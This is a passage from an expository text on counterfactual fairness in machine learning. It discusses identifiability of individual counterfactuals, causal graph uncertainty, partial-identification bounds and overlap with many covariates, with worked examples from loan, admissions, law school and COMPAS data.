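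Anthis and Veitch tested the correspondence on a standard income dataset, to which they added an artificial protected attribute and each kind of bias in turn. For the counterfactually fair predictor, the gap between groups was at most 0.004 on the matching criterion and between 0.08 and 0.82 on the others.

The result requires that nothing confounds the attribute, and that the attribute and outcome have only a "purely spurious" association, meaning that once the attribute is known, only the part of X that the attribute doesn't affect helps to predict Y. The second requirement rules out many of the cases that motivate fairness research, such as when a group's lower pay makes it harder for its members to repay loans.

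The equivalence also requires *faithfulness*, which means that no causal effects happen to cancel exactly. This is a reasonable assumption about nature, but less so about a trained predictor. Anthis and Veitch suggest using existing group fairness tools to enforce counterfactual fairness, but an algorithm that trains a predictor to satisfy parity may do so by finding weights whose effects cancel across the group. Silva's standardised score also does this, by subtracting the group mean to offset the attribute's effect on X. The equivalence is therefore safer for checking a predictor built without aiming at parity than for building a new predictor.

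### Parity among people of equal ability

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) keeps the link to parity but restricts the comparison to similar people. It considers a school that predicts students' grades. A student's ability, V, is a background variable independent of gender, A. (V here is no longer the set of observed variables.) Ability, gender and random noise determine the coursework record, X, which affects next year's grade, Y.

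They assume that a known function ψ recovers ability exactly from the record and gender, so V = ψ(X, A). The counterfactual calculation then differs from the usual one in its last step. After recovering a student's ability and changing the student's gender, the analyst draws a new record at random from those that students of that ability and the other gender produce. Chance influences on the original record, such as a neighbour who distracted the student from homework, therefore don't carry over to the counterfactual one.

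With this re-sampled noise, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity conditional on V:

P(Ŷ ≤ y | V = v, A = 0) = P(Ŷ ≤ y | V = v, A = 1) for every v and y.

This follows because a randomly drawn record for a girl of ability v has the same distribution as the records of actual girls of ability v. The counterfactual comparison therefore becomes a comparison between two groups of real students.

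The equivalence depends on drawing fresh noise. A standard counterfactual keeps the person's actual noise, and conditional parity doesn't guarantee fairness in that sense. Among students of the same ability, a predictor could favour girls who had good luck and boys who had bad luck, and the distributions of predictions for girls and boys could still match. Generali Lince and colleagues consider fresh noise more suitable because it averages out accidents. That is defensible if the noise is accidental, but in practice the noise includes everything about the student that V omits.

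The most accurate fair predictor finds the rank of a student's original prediction among students of the same gender and ability, then averages the predictions at that rank across genders, weighted by group size. If the 70th percentile of predictions for students of a given ability is 68 for girls and 74 for boys, and the groups are equally large, a student of either gender at that rank gets 71. This changes the predictions as little as possible, which follows from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement.

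Since few students share exactly the same ability, the method divides V into intervals and makes the correction within each. Narrow intervals group more similar students but leave fewer in each. With the best width, the remaining unfairness after n students is, with high probability, at most

C (log n / n)^(1/3),

where C is a constant and unfairness is the average squared distance between the groups' distributions of predictions and their common average. The extra prediction error shrinks at the same rate. Apart from the logarithm, halving this bound takes eight times as many students. Generali Lince and colleagues also prove that no method can estimate the best fair predictor at a faster rate in general.

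The number of covariates doesn't appear in the exponent because ψ is assumed to be known. The correction uses only two numbers per student, ability and prediction, so all the difficulty of handling a long record is in estimating V.

In practice, Generali Lince and colleagues estimate V with methods that others developed. For the law school data, they use Kusner and colleagues' Level 2 model and infer each student's knowledge from the test scores and the first-year grade. The grade is the outcome to be predicted, so an admissions office wouldn't have it for a new applicant.

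For the Communities and Crime dataset, which has more than 100 features, the researchers used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into one number and tries to reconstruct the record from it. That number still carried information about the protected attribute. The corrected predictions retained about 15% of the original gap between groups, and their error was 11% higher than the uncorrected model's. When the researchers added a penalty that made the number nearly independent of the attribute, the gap almost vanished and the error was 32% higher. Even with the penalty, there is no evidence that the number measures ability, and conditional parity with respect to one such number does not ensure parity with respect to another.

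### What fair decisions can cost

A fairness constraint may reduce other things besides accuracy. Consider a college that can admit half its applicants. Its officials all want more graduates, but disagree about how much weight to place on admitting students from an underrepresented group. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if there is another policy within this limit that every official would prefer.

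Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, prove that under fairly mild conditions, counterfactually fair policies are strongly Pareto dominated for almost every distribution of applicants. "Almost every" is used here in its technical sense, meaning that exceptions are as rare as a dart landing on one exact point. The same is true of policies that satisfy several related causal criteria.

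An undominated policy has to set a cut-off in each group and admit everyone whose expected benefit is above it. With two groups there are only two cut-offs, and the limit on places already ties one to the other. Fairness adds more conditions than these cut-offs can generally satisfy, so an undominated policy meets them all only by coincidence.

The example has 100,000 hypothetical applicants, a third of them from the underrepresented group. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both preparation for college and test scores. The college sees only each applicant's race and test score. In the model's equations, an admitted student has a 50% chance of graduating with the underrepresented group's average preparation and a 73% chance with the other group's. For each admitted student, the officials' objective counts the chance of graduation, plus a bonus of ¼ if the student is from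 the underrepresented group.

The best counterfactually fair policy is a lottery that ignores test scores and admits each applicant with probability ½. It would admit about 16,700 of the 33,300 applicants from the underrepresented group. Another policy would admit more applicants from that group and produce more graduates.

Only a lottery is fair here. Under a fair policy, the highest admission chance any applicant has must equal that applicant's average chance across all the scores they might have had in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does. In this model the applicant might have had any score, so everyone in the other group must have the maximum chance. The same argument in reverse shows that everyone in the first group must have it too. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race didn't affect age, a fair policy could use age but still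 not test scores.

The lottery result does not hold if race shifts everyone's score by the same amount c, because the college can then use cut-offs that are c points apart. Under the income equation, the lender could likewise approve applicants in group 0 with incomes of at least $50,000 and those in group 1 with at least $40,000, which is equivalent to requiring U of at least 0.

The college example is close to this exception. Under its equations, moving someone out of the underrepresented group would raise their score by 9 + E + M points, where E and M are the person's opportunities and preparation within that group. This increase varies between people only because the score equation includes the product of E and M. Without that term, everyone's score would rise by 8 points and the lottery would no longer be necessary. Nilforoshan and colleagues reasonably expect real effects of race to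 vary between people. But Kusner and colleagues assume in their Level 3 models that these effects don't vary. The criterion stays useful in those models because of this assumption, which no data can confirm.

### What a defender can answer

Silva's main answer is to distinguish predictions from decisions. Counterfactual fairness limits the information that goes into a prediction, such as a forecast of first-year grades. A college can then combine the forecast with other aims, including a minimum intake from some group. Nobody should expect the criterion alone to produce an efficient allocation of places. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that the literature often blurs the distinction, and study only decisions.

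If the college adjusts its decisions after making fair predictions, an applicant's chance of admission may again depend on race. The fairness guarantee then applies only to the prediction.

Anthis and Veitch question how researchers measure the loss of accuracy. If the data are biased, a fair predictor may look worse on them and still do better in an unbiased population. They prove that if the bias came from selection on the predictors, the best counterfactually fair predictor is also the most accurate of all predictors in the unbiased population. The same holds for selection on the outcome if the outcome is equally common in both populations. The theorem does not cover measurement error, but in their experiment with it, the fair predictor was less accurate than an unconstrained one on biased data (77% against 83%) and more accurate on unbiased data (82% against 80%).

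This doesn't solve the college's problem. Its model has no selection or recording errors, and race affects graduation through preparation, so the association between race and graduation isn't purely spurious. Fewer students would actually graduate under the lottery.

A defender of counterfactual fairness can accept that loss and argue about who should bear it. For example, when customers avoid a group's businesses, there is a real risk that those businesses will default on their loans, and Silva suggests that governments or charities share that risk. Similarly, universities could make it easier for struggling students to transfer.

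Others would change the measure of fairness. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) returns to the college example and compares each group's graduation rate under a policy with the rate it would have if the college didn't exist. Many efficient policies can satisfy a fairness requirement based on this comparison. Nilforoshan and colleagues prefer to put the value of diversity directly into the college's objective and choose the policy with the best expected results. That still requires causal knowledge of how admission affects a student's chance of graduating, but a college could learn about this by randomising some of its offers.

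## Why data do not determine an individual's counterfactual

A college that randomises some of its offers can learn how admission changes the graduation rate. But it can't learn what outcome a particular applicant would have had in the other group, because it observes each applicant in only one. A larger sample doesn't help, since it only adds more people with one observed outcome each.

A quantity is *identified* if an analyst with unlimited data could compute it under the stated assumptions. Individual counterfactuals usually aren't identified. This logical problem is separate from the statistical problem of having many covariates and few people, which eases as the sample grows.

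### Two models that fit equally well

Suppose that a test score X follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in group 0, written N(0,1), and N(1,1) in group 1. The analyst has so many records that both distributions are known exactly. Let U be a background variable that follows N(0,1) and is independent of group. Here are two causal models of the score:

- The *shift model*: X = A + U.
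- The *flip model*: X = U in group 0, and X = 1 − U in group 1.

The normal distribution is symmetric, so −U has the same distribution as U, and 1 − U follows N(1,1). Both models therefore reproduce the records. Someone in group 0 with a score of 2 has U = 2 in either model. Their counterfactual score is 1 + 2 = 3 in the shift model, near the top of group 1, and 1 − 2 = −1 in the flip model, near the bottom.

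Even randomly assigning people to groups would not distinguish the two models, because both predict N(0,1) for people assigned to group 0 and N(1,1) for people assigned to group 1. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) gives a counterexample of this kind, in which the background variable is independent of the cause and the counterfactual is still ambiguous.

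This ambiguity also affects fairness. The predictor Ŷ = X − A equals U in the shift model, so it is counterfactually fair. In the flip model, the person with a score of 2 gets a prediction of 2 in group 0 and −1 − 1 = −2 in group 1. Even with unlimited data, an auditor could not tell whether switching this person's group would leave the prediction the same or change it by four standard deviations.

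The shift model (ρ = 1) and the flip model (ρ = −1) sit at the two extremes of the correlation ρ that Silva used to separate counterfactual fairness from demographic parity. Every value in between also fits the records. If ρ = 0, a person's actual score gives no information about their counterfactual score.

Most people would reject the flip model for test scores because they don't believe that the best students in one group would have been the worst in the other. But that belief comes from an understanding of how scores arise, and the records contain nothing to support it. A reversal is more plausible in other settings, such as performance reviews, where assertiveness might raise a man's rating and lower a woman's.

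### More covariates leave more freedom

With d covariates, let U be a list of d independent N(0,1) variables. In group 0, X = U. In group 1,

X = μ + RU,

where μ is the list of group 1's averages and R is any rotation, which turns the whole list about the origin without changing its length. The distribution of U is the same in every direction, so every choice of R gives the same distribution in group 1. A person in group 0 with covariates x has the counterfactual μ + Rx.

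With two covariates, μ = (1, 0) and a person at (2, 0), the counterfactual is (3, 0) if R is the identity, (1, 2) if R is a counterclockwise quarter turn, and (−1, 0) if R is a half turn. In the quarter-turn model, whatever makes people score high on the first covariate in group 0 makes them score high on the second in group 1.

A rotation in two dimensions has one free angle, and a rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2. That is 45 angles for ten covariates and 294,528 for a list of 768 numbers like the one in Kashyap and colleagues' heart attack study. No amount of data from this population would narrow down any of them.

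It is possible to work out how far apart two such counterfactuals usually are:

1. The squared length of x is a sum of d squared N(0,1) variables, which averages d. The person is therefore about √d from the group's average.
2. Rotations preserve length, so each counterfactual is also about √d from μ.
3. Two rotations chosen at random send x in nearly perpendicular directions when d is large. By Pythagoras, the two counterfactuals are about √(d + d) = √(2d) apart.
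4. Two unrelated members of group 1 differ on each covariate by an amount with variance 2, so they are also about √(2d) apart.

Two models that both fit the data perfectly can therefore give counterfactuals for the same person that are as far apart as two randomly chosen people. For 768 independent covariates, that distance is about 39 standard deviations.

### What monotonicity settles

The usual way to rule out the flip model is to assume *monotonicity*, as Zhang and colleagues did for the pain scores in the opioid trial. Under this assumption, a higher U gives a higher X in both groups, so people would keep their rank if their group changed. A score of 2 is at the 97.7th percentile of group 0, and that percentile is 3 in group 1, so the counterfactual is 3. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues state more generally that monotonicity determines every counterfactual for a single variable whose background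 is independent of its causes. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) describes monotonicity as plausible but untestable.

With several covariates, people no longer have a single rank, because neither (2, 0) nor (0, 2) is higher than the other. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues say it is unclear how to extend the condition that people keep their rank to this case. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that results for several dimensions were missing, and looks for assumptions under which they can be proved.

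An analyst has to add a further rule to determine an individual's counterfactual, and different rules give different answers. Suppose income and debt each follow N(0,1) in both groups, but are uncorrelated in group 0 and have a correlation of 0.6 in group 1. A person in group 0 has an income of 2 and a debt of 0.

| Rule | Counterfactual income | Counterfactual debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income comes first and affects debt | 2.0 | 1.2 |
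| Debt comes first and affects income | 1.6 | 0 |
| Least total movement | 1.90 | 0.63 |

If income comes first, the person keeps their rank in income, and their debt in group 1 is 0.6 times income plus 0.8 times their own debt term, or 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.2. Reversing the order gives an income of 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The third row uses optimal transport with squared distance. All three rules reproduce the records exactly.

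A causal order is at least a claim about the world that experts can debate. But it is not enough without monotonicity, because each equation could still contain a flip. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) examines what else models with the same variable order must have in common before they agree on counterfactuals. The least-movement rule needs no order, but there is no obvious reason why belonging to another group should change people as little as possible. Its result also depends on units. If the analyst measures debt in smaller units, the same differences become larger numbers, so the rule gives more weight to keeping debt fixed and the result moves towards the second row.

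Extra recorded variables sometimes help determine the counterfactual. Suppose that older people score higher in both groups, and that U is independent of group among people of the same age. In the flip model, older members of group 1 would score lower, so the records rule that model out. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove a version of this for several dimensions, provided the distribution of U varies enough with the recorded variable. This condition is hard to meet when U has many dimensions. If age shifts U in only one direction, every rotation that leaves this direction in place still fits the data.

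### Uncertainty about the causal graph

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows which variables affect which, but in practice this causal graph is uncertain too. Even the five variables in the law school example allow 29,281 causal graphs without loops. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025, *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*).

Data rule out many graphs but rarely leave just one. The graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply that A and C are independent among people with the same B, and imply no other independence. If A is the protected attribute, the covariates B and C are both its descendants in the first graph, and neither is in the other two. A Level 1 predictor may use only non-descendants of A, so it could use neither covariate under the first graph and both under the others.

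*Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Wei and colleagues, 2022) showed how to build a Level 1 predictor in this situation. The method sorts covariates into definite descendants, definite non-descendants and possible descendants, according to whether the graphs that fit the data agree. A cautious predictor uses only definite non-descendants, and a relaxed one adds possible descendants.

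They tested both on simulated data, generating 1,000 records from each of 100 random graphs per size. Each graph had twice as many arrows as variables. They measured unfairness as the average change in the prediction for a person when the attribute changes.

| Predictor | Unfairness, 10 variables | Error, 10 variables | Unfairness, 40 variables | Error, 40 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.288 | 0.621 | 0.095 | 0.600 |
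| Relaxed | 0.023 | 1.031 | 0.009 | 0.755 |
| Cautious | 0 | 1.137 | 0 | 0.800 |

The cautious predictor's error is 83% higher than the full model's with 10 variables, but 33% higher with 40. This gap may not shrink in other large datasets. In these sparse random graphs, the attribute seems to matter less as variables are added, whereas most entries in a medical record could be descendants of the attribute.

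Zuo, Wei and colleagues also found that the ambiguity about descendants disappears if nothing else in the graph causes the attribute. Every covariate is then either a definite descendant or a definite non-descendant. This assumption is reasonable for sex, which schooling and salary can't affect. In the records of 395 secondary-school students, the method classified alcohol use, going out and study time as descendants of sex. A predictor that ignored them had almost the same error as the full model (3.51 against 3.49).

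Level 1 also avoids the problem of the shift and flip models, because non-descendants keep their values whatever the equations are. But the method assumes no hidden confounders, and it relies on an algorithm to find the right set of graphs.

Valério and colleagues address the related problem of auditing an existing model. They resample the data, usually 100 times, and run a graph-finding algorithm on each sample. They collect every graph that fits, fit equations to each one, and compute everyone's counterfactuals under all of them. This gives a range for the share of people whose decision would change.

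A simulation with an attribute and two covariates, X₁ and X₂, measured how many of a logistic regression's negative predictions would become positive if people in group 0 belonged to group 1.

| Assumption about the graph | Average share that changes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0 to 60% |
| Neither covariate affects the attribute | 58% | 50 to 67% |
| The attribute does not directly affect X₁ | 0.4% | 0 to 7% |

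The data and the predictor are the same in every row. Yet an auditor who rules out one arrow would conclude that the model is fair, while one who makes the more reasonable assumption about order would conclude that it is very unfair.

Valério and colleagues then audited models they had trained to predict reoffending on the COMPAS data, which cover defendants in Broward County, Florida, and are named after the commercial risk score that courts there used. They assumed that race, age and sex come before criminal history. A logistic regression predicted that some of the white defendants would not reoffend. Had those defendants been Black, it would have predicted that 27% of them would reoffend, with an interval of 25 to 29%. For another type of model, the interval was 28.8 to 28.8%.

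Intervals this narrow are misleading. The method fits linear equations to every graph and assumes no hidden confounders, so the intervals account for disagreement about the arrows but not for other possible equations or hidden confounders.

### Hidden causes

In the loan example, income is 50 − 10A + U, and U averages −4 in group 1 because its members are younger. Suppose nobody recorded age, and the analyst assumes that U is independent of group. The analyst will then attribute the whole gap of 14 in average income to group membership. The applicant who earns 45 will appear to have a background of 9 and a counterfactual income of 59, when the true values are 5 and 55. A lender who scored people on this estimated background would give everyone in group 1 four points too many, and the score would no longer be counterfactually fair.

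Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, measured how much damage hidden causes could do when they link covariates to each other. They returned to the law school data, with an added arrow from GPA to LSAT. A student's family circumstances, for example, might affect both scores. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the GPA and LSAT equations as if their errors were independent, and train a fair predictor on the two residuals.
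2. Choose a correlation p between the errors, and refit the equations with that correlation built in.
3. Use the refitted equations to generate each student's counterfactual scores.
4. Feed these scores to the predictor and record the average squared change in its predictions.

The data can't determine the correlation p, so the analyst tries a range of values and asks experts which are plausible. In the law school data, unfairness rose quickly as p moved away from zero, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Negative correlations led to less unfairness than positive ones. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the early rise came from a slightly wrong model and the later one from numerical instability, so the curve is not a clean measurement of confounding.

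One reason to expect a mild effect is that the errors a hidden cause introduces can cancel out. Suppose that belonging to a group lowers GPA by 1 point and directly lowers LSAT by 2, and that each point of GPA raises LSAT by 3. The total effect on LSAT is −2 − 3 = −5. If a hidden cause makes each point of GPA appear to raise LSAT by 4, the regression will estimate the direct effect as −1, and the total is still −1 − 4 = −5. So when the attribute itself is unconfounded and the equations are linear, the residuals, and any predictor based on them, remain fair. This kind of hidden cause matters only when the equations curve, as the polynomials in this study could, or when the fitting method distorts them.

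A second test used a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service to predict health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation, with race as the protected attribute. Three covariates have three possible error correlations, and the worst combination isn't always the one with every correlation at its limit, so the researchers used an optimiser to search for it. The curve had much the same shape. With 768 covariates, there would be 294,528 correlations to search.

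In both datasets, the fair predictor's unfairness stayed below that of ordinary models, whether or not those models used race as an input. But Kilbertus and colleagues measured the ordinary models' unfairness differently, by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's. That distance includes legitimate differences in accuracy, so the comparison doesn't establish that the fair predictor is safer.

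### Requiring fairness under several models

*When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) shows that if experts can't agree on one model, requiring a predictor to be fair under all of their models is too strict. In its example, a university predicts whether students will graduate on time. Race affects whether a student has a job, and a job affects hours of study, but experts might disagree about whether race also affects study in other ways, or whether a job affects graduation directly. Each additional model adds constraints, until the only predictor left gives everyone the same prediction.

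In the test score example, any function of X − A is fair under the shift model. If the predictor must also be fair under the flip model, only functions of |X − A| remain, and these give the same value to a student two points above the group average as to one two points below. Adding a model with ρ = 0, in which the counterfactual score could be anything, leaves no predictor based on X and A except a constant.

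Russell and colleagues therefore relax the requirement. A predictor is *(ε, δ)-approximately* counterfactually fair if, for every person, its prediction changes by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. When a model gives exact counterfactuals, δ is 0. To train such a predictor f, they minimise

prediction error + λ × (sum over models of the average of max{0, |f(x, a) − f(x′, a′)| − ε}),

where x′ holds the person's counterfactual covariates under the model in question. The penalty is zero for anyone whose prediction changes by less than ε. The designer then chooses the smallest weight λ that achieves the required fairness.

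How much this helps depends on how strongly the models disagree. With the predictor w(X − A), where w is a weight, the prediction for the person with a score of 2 doesn't change under the shift model but changes by 4w under the flip model. A tolerance of 0.1 therefore limits w to 0.025, which makes the predictor almost constant. If the rival models were X = A + U and X = 1.1A + U, the prediction would change by at most 0.1w, and w could be as large as 1.

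A reviewer for the NeurIPS conference, where the paper appeared, asked where the list of candidate models would come from. People who don't know the true model often have only data rather than a list of fully specified alternatives. The method protects people from unfairness only under the models that somebody thought to include.

### Computing bounds

Another response is to find every answer consistent with the data. Suppose that 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 have steady jobs, that nothing confounds the relationship between group and employment, and that a lender approves exactly the people with steady jobs. What is the chance that a refused member of group 1 would have been approved in group 0?

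If group 1's members all belonged to group 0, 60% of them would have steady jobs. At one extreme, the 40% who already have jobs would keep them and another 20% would gain them, so a third of the refused 60% would be approved. At the other extreme, all of the refused 60% would have jobs and the other 40% would lose theirs. The chance that a refused member of group 1 would have been approved as a member of group 0 is therefore between 1/3 and 1. It is 1/3 under monotonicity, the assumption that nobody would lose a job by moving to group 0.

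Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, worked out when bounds are needed, assuming a known causal graph, no hidden confounders and no knowledge of the equations. Under these assumptions, the counterfactual is unidentified exactly when the evidence about the person includes a variable that the attribute affects and that in turn affects the prediction. An average over the whole population avoids this problem. But counterfactual fairness uses all of a person's covariates as evidence, so the problem arises whenever a predictor uses income, test scores or anything else that the attribute affects.

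They calculate their bounds by replacing the unknown counterfactual values of these descendants with whichever values give the highest and lowest chance of a positive prediction. In a simulation with five yes-or-no variables and 100,000 records, they used two of the variables to group people into four profiles. The bounds on the attribute's effect were 23 to 29 percentage points wide. For one profile, the effect lay between 10.5 and 39.9 points, which is enough to establish unfairness. For another, it lay between −8.2 and 14.7 points, so an auditor with a tolerance of 5 points could not reach a verdict.

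Wu, Zhang and Wu also adjust a predictor until both of its bounds are within tolerance. The adjusted predictor must respond only weakly to the attribute's descendants, which makes it less accurate. In census data on income, a logistic regression was right 77.2% of the time, the adjusted predictor 69.5%, and a Level 1 predictor 66.9%. A Level 3 predictor, which is built on the assumption of additive errors, was right 73.9% of the time but violated the tolerance. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, extended the approach to effects along chosen pathways.

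In *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, Su, Tan and colleagues (2026) compute bounds when the causal graph is uncertain. They go through the possible sets of descendants rather than every graph that fits. If k of the covariates in a person's profile may or may not be descendants, there are 2ᵏ sets to check. In a simulation with 20 variables, the bounds contained the true effect for all four profiles and were 26 to 30 points wide, about as wide as those Wu, Zhang and Wu obtained with five variables. But these profiles also contained only two variables, so the experiment doesn't show how wide the bounds would be for a person described by all 20.

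Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, also allow for hidden confounders. Their algorithm samples many causal models that fit the data and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. They applied it to the COMPAS risk score to ask how a woman's chance of a high score would change if she were a man.

| Prior charges | Current charge | Change in percentage points |
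|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | Misdemeanour | 8 to 47 |
| Two or fewer | Felony | −6 to 31 |
| More than two | Misdemeanour | −36 to 7 |
| More than two | Felony | −41 to −2 |

Every interval is at least 37 points wide, even though the researchers reduced each variable to two values. The true effect could also fall outside the interval, because the 95% level depends partly on how the algorithm weights models that fit equally well.

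The results for race depend heavily on the graph. Rho and colleagues combined a graph-finding algorithm with their own knowledge and arrived at a graph in which race has no effect on criminal history or on the score, so the score is counterfactually fair with respect to race. Valério and colleagues assumed that there were no hidden confounders, allowed race to affect criminal history, and found large violations in the models they had trained on the same county's records. Rho and colleagues also report a racial gap of 23 to 28 points in high scores. They attribute it to hidden common causes such as neighbourhood, and think it should count as unfair. The interval is narrow because their graph rules out any effect of race, which makes the spurious effect equal to the observed gap.

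### How bounds grow with the number of variables

The sampling algorithm needs enough hidden states to represent every causal model that could produce the data. If hidden causes link all the variables, it needs one more state than there are possible combinations of the variables' values, so each additional yes-or-no variable nearly doubles the number. Rho and colleagues needed at least 17 states to analyse race, 33 for age and 65 for sex. Even with 40 states, the sampling for age failed to converge for people with two or fewer prior charges.

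More computing power would not prevent the bounds themselves from widening. Let p be the share of group 1 with exactly the same record as the person in question, and q the approval rate in group 0. If nothing confounds group and record, and the analyst assumes nothing about the equations, the chance that this person would have been approved in group 0 lies between

max(0, p + q − 1) / p and min(p, q) / p.

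In the steady-job example, p and q are both 0.6, so the range is 1/3 to 1. Suppose the form also asks about savings, half of the people without steady jobs in group 1 have no savings, and the approval rate in group 0 is still 60%. For someone in group 1 with neither a steady job nor savings, p is 0.3 and the range becomes 0 to 1, so adding one question has made the bounds uninformative.

The same happens to anyone whose exact record is less common in their own group than approvals are in the other group, and also less common than refusals are there. When medical records have hundreds of entries, this applies to practically every patient, so any narrower answer about an individual has to come from assumptions about the causal graph and its equations.

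## What many covariates do to causal estimates

Causal estimates from a finite dataset with many covariates can be badly wrong, even when the analyst's causal graph and assumptions are correct and unlimited data would therefore give the right answer.

Kashyap and colleagues write that calculating counterfactual quantities in high dimensions "can be complex and unstable", and cite *The Future of Causal Inference* (Mitra, Roy and Small, 2022), a commentary that lists ten promising research areas. According to Roberts's summary in *Causal Inference*, the commentary's entry on high-dimensional data is about choosing which of many possible confounders to adjust for, and algorithmic fairness is a separate entry. The commentary therefore supports the general view that many covariates make causal estimation harder, but a list of research areas can't show that an individual's counterfactual is unstable,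 or by how much.

Wyss, Yanover and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning for improving high-dimensional proxy confounder adjustment in healthcare database studies*, cite more direct evidence from earlier studies of rare events, where estimates of drug effects were unstable and depended heavily on how many covariates the analyst included. Those studies estimated average effects rather than individual counterfactuals.

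### How small differences add up

To estimate the effect of group membership, an analyst compares people from the two groups who are otherwise alike. This requires *overlap*, meaning that people with any given covariates have a non-negligible probability of belonging to each group.

Take two equally large groups and d independent covariates. Each covariate follows N(0,1) in group 0 and N(0.2,1) in group 1. A gap of 0.2 standard deviations is small, and someone who knew only one of the covariates could guess a person's group correctly just 54% of the time. But the evidence accumulates:

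1. By Bayes' rule, a covariate with value x multiplies the odds that the person belongs to group 1 by exp(0.2x − 0.02).
2. In group 1, x averages 0.2, so each covariate adds 0.02 on average to the logarithm of the odds. The typical odds for a member of group 1 are therefore exp(0.02d).
3. The log odds vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.2√d. The best guess is whichever group has the better odds, and it is correct with probability Φ(0.1√d), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

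The same calculation gives the share of people whose probability of belonging to group 1 is between 10% and 90%.

| Covariates | Correct guesses | Typical odds for the person's own group | People between 10% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 1.2 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 84% | 7.4 to 1 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5 × 10⁸ to 1 | 0.2% |

With 1,000 covariates, hardly anyone in group 1 has a counterpart in group 0, even though the groups look almost the same on each covariate separately.

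The example exaggerates the problem for covariates that repeat the same information. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the gaps stayed the same, guesses based on 1,000 covariates would be correct only 56% of the time. But a single entry can destroy overlap. If the attribute is sex, for example, a record of a pregnancy reveals it.

### What happens to the weights

*Inverse-probability weighting* is a common way to adjust for differences between groups. Suppose an analyst wants to know the average outcome that members of group 0 would have had in group 1. The analyst takes the actual members of group 1 and gives each a weight of

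P(A = 0 | x) / P(A = 1 | x),

so that the weighted group resembles group 0. People who are unusual for group 1 then count for more.

With 100 covariates, a typical member of group 1 has a weight of about 0.14. A member of group 1 who looks like a typical member of group 0 has a weight of 7.4, and about one in 44 members of group 1 looks at least that much like group 0. With 1,000 covariates, such a person would have a weight of about 500 million, but only one in 8 billion members of group 1 would look that much like group 0.

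The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted people whose average would be as precise as the weighted average. Its formula is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each person's weight. In this example, it is about n × exp(−0.04d) for a large group of n people with d covariates. If group 1 has 10,000 members, the effective sample size is about 6,700 with 10 covariates and 180 with 100. With 1,000 covariates, a few people would dominate the average, and even they would look little like group 0.

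An analyst who wants an average for the whole population uses the weight 1/P(A = 1 | x) instead. These weights can look harmless even when nobody sampled from group 1 resembles group 0. In a sample of 10,000 with 1,000 covariates, for example, almost every member of group 1 would have a weight close to 1, because people with enormous weights are too rare to turn up.

### A limit on how much groups can differ

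D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, worked out what overlap requires of two groups as a whole. They studied *strict overlap*, which requires that for some fixed η,

η ≤ P(A = 1 | x) ≤ 1 − η for everyone.

Many modern estimators rely on this condition. They divide by these probabilities, so their variance can grow without limit as the probabilities approach 0 or 1.

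With equally large groups and independent covariates of variance 1, the average gap between the groups' covariate means can be at most

√(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) / √d.

For η = 0.1, this is about 2.67/√d, which is 0.84 for 10 covariates, 0.27 for 100 and 0.08 for 1,000. A gap of 0.2 on every covariate is therefore impossible from 178 covariates on. The argument, for η = 0.1, goes as follows:

1. Let r(x) be how many times more common the covariates x are in group 1 than in group 0. Strict overlap keeps r between 1/9 and 9.
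2. Within group 0, r averages 1. A quantity with an average of 1 and these limits has a variance of at most (1 − 1/9) × (9 − 1) = 7.1.
3. Take any numerical summary of the covariates, such as their sum. Weighting the members of group 0 by r turns the summary's average in group 0 into its average in group 1. The gap between the two averages therefore equals the covariance of the summary and r, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. So the groups can differ by at most √7.1 = 2.67 standard deviations on any summary.
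4. If d independent covariates each differ by 0.2, their sum differs by 0.2d, but its standard deviation is only √d. The gap grows faster than the limit allows.

This constraint applies to the population, so collecting more people doesn't relax it. D'Amour and colleagues also prove that under strict overlap, no classifier can predict the group with accuracy above 1 − η. So if an auditor finds a model that reliably predicts the group with over 90% accuracy, strict overlap fails at η = 0.1. Lower accuracy doesn't show that strict overlap holds. With 100 covariates in the example, the best possible accuracy is 84%, but nearly half the population is outside the limits.

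Normally distributed covariates violate strict overlap whenever the groups' means differ, because one group vastly outnumbers the other far enough out in the tails. With a single covariate and a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, this has no practical consequence, since a person would have to be about 11 standard deviations from the average for their probability of belonging to a given group to fall below 10% or rise above 90%, but with hundreds of such covariates, ordinary people fall outside that range.

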